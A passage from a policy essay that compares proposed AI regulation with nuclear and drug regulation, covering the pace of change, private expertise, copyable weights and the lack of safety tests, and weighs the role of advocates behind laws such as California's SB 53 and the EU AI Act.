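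The works on domestic safety rules were among the most optimistic. Several propose a single outside regulator. Some propose requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as nuclear regulation does. This would be harder for AI, partly because AI changes so fast. The AEC took two and a half years to move from interim cooling criteria to a final rule, while Google released four models in about five weeks in late 2026. A drug also stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an approved model or connect it to new tools, so the approval may soon be out of date.

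Most AI expertise is in private companies. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that when today's nuclear order took shape in the 1950s, states largely controlled risky nuclear technologies, while industry plays a much larger part in developing AI. Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall could check the AEC's claims with scientists at a government-funded laboratory. Drug companies knew more than the FDA about their products, but any doctor could notice a side effect, as Leslie Florence did with thalidomide. People who want to check a frontier model's safety depend much more on the company that built it, unless a regulator can force the company to give access.

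Software is easy to copy, too. Merrell could stop distributing thalidomide, and a utility can shut down a reactor. But once someone has published or stolen a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can retrieve every copy, so the Commission's power to order a recall is much less useful. Some researchers in Hatz's review would instead control advanced computer chips, as governments control uranium. They admit that chips are harder to detect and that leaked weights have no direct nuclear equivalent.

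Finally, specialists have no agreed test of whether an AI model is safe. The FDA can ask for a well-controlled trial, and the AEC had a maximum temperature for fuel cladding. But METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's July 2026 models might have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds.

The AEC set its temperature limit while specialists still disagreed about whether emergency cooling would work, so this last difference is smaller than it looks. Röhrlich makes a similar point about weapons, arguing that people negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology rather than finding it in the technology itself. An AI regulator could also set a limit before scientists agree, provided it can change the limit later.

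### The case for and against individual advocates

Future victims of an AI accident cannot organise, so someone has to act on their behalf. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, while the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed five business groups that opposed it or wanted it amended. Without the sponsors, legislators would have heard much more from the bill's critics than from its supporters.

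Advocates can also have a proposal ready when politicians become receptive. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz summarises, found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered plans for international control of atomic energy that would normally have seemed naive. The plans failed, but governments could consider them only because someone had prepared them.

One objection is that advocates answer to nobody. Voters can remove Scott Wiener, but not the groups that help draft his bills or those groups' funders. AI companies and their executives have paid for campaigns on both sides. An advocate can also mislead people without lying, as John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin probably did with their estimate of 17,000 cancers.

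Success may also provoke a backlash. Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores gave other politicians a reason to avoid the subject. A campaign for oversight might also teach the public to fear AI in general, which could deprive people of useful products without preventing the specific failures that worry researchers.

The American parties have not yet split neatly over AI. California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, and Grassley's bill has four Democratic and two Republican cosponsors. An advocate who turned AI safety into one party's cause might win a law sooner, but the other party would have more reason to repeal it.

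Advocates also tend to take the law they can get while politicians are paying attention, and this can write a rule into law too early. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 computing operations may soon be a poor guide to danger. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with an annual recommendation from the state's Department of Technology, so changing the threshold now takes a new law. The European Commission can change its own threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, usually within three months.

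On balance, the objections are stronger against advocates who negotiate a particular rule in private than against those who question officials in public, as Ford did. His influence came partly from procedures that anyone could have used, and the other side could answer him. Current AI law offers few such procedures. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives outsiders anything like the cross-examination that exposed doubts inside the AEC. The AI Act gives companies that build products on a general-purpose model a specific right to complain about its developer, but campaigners have no similar right. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but may ignore reports from the public.
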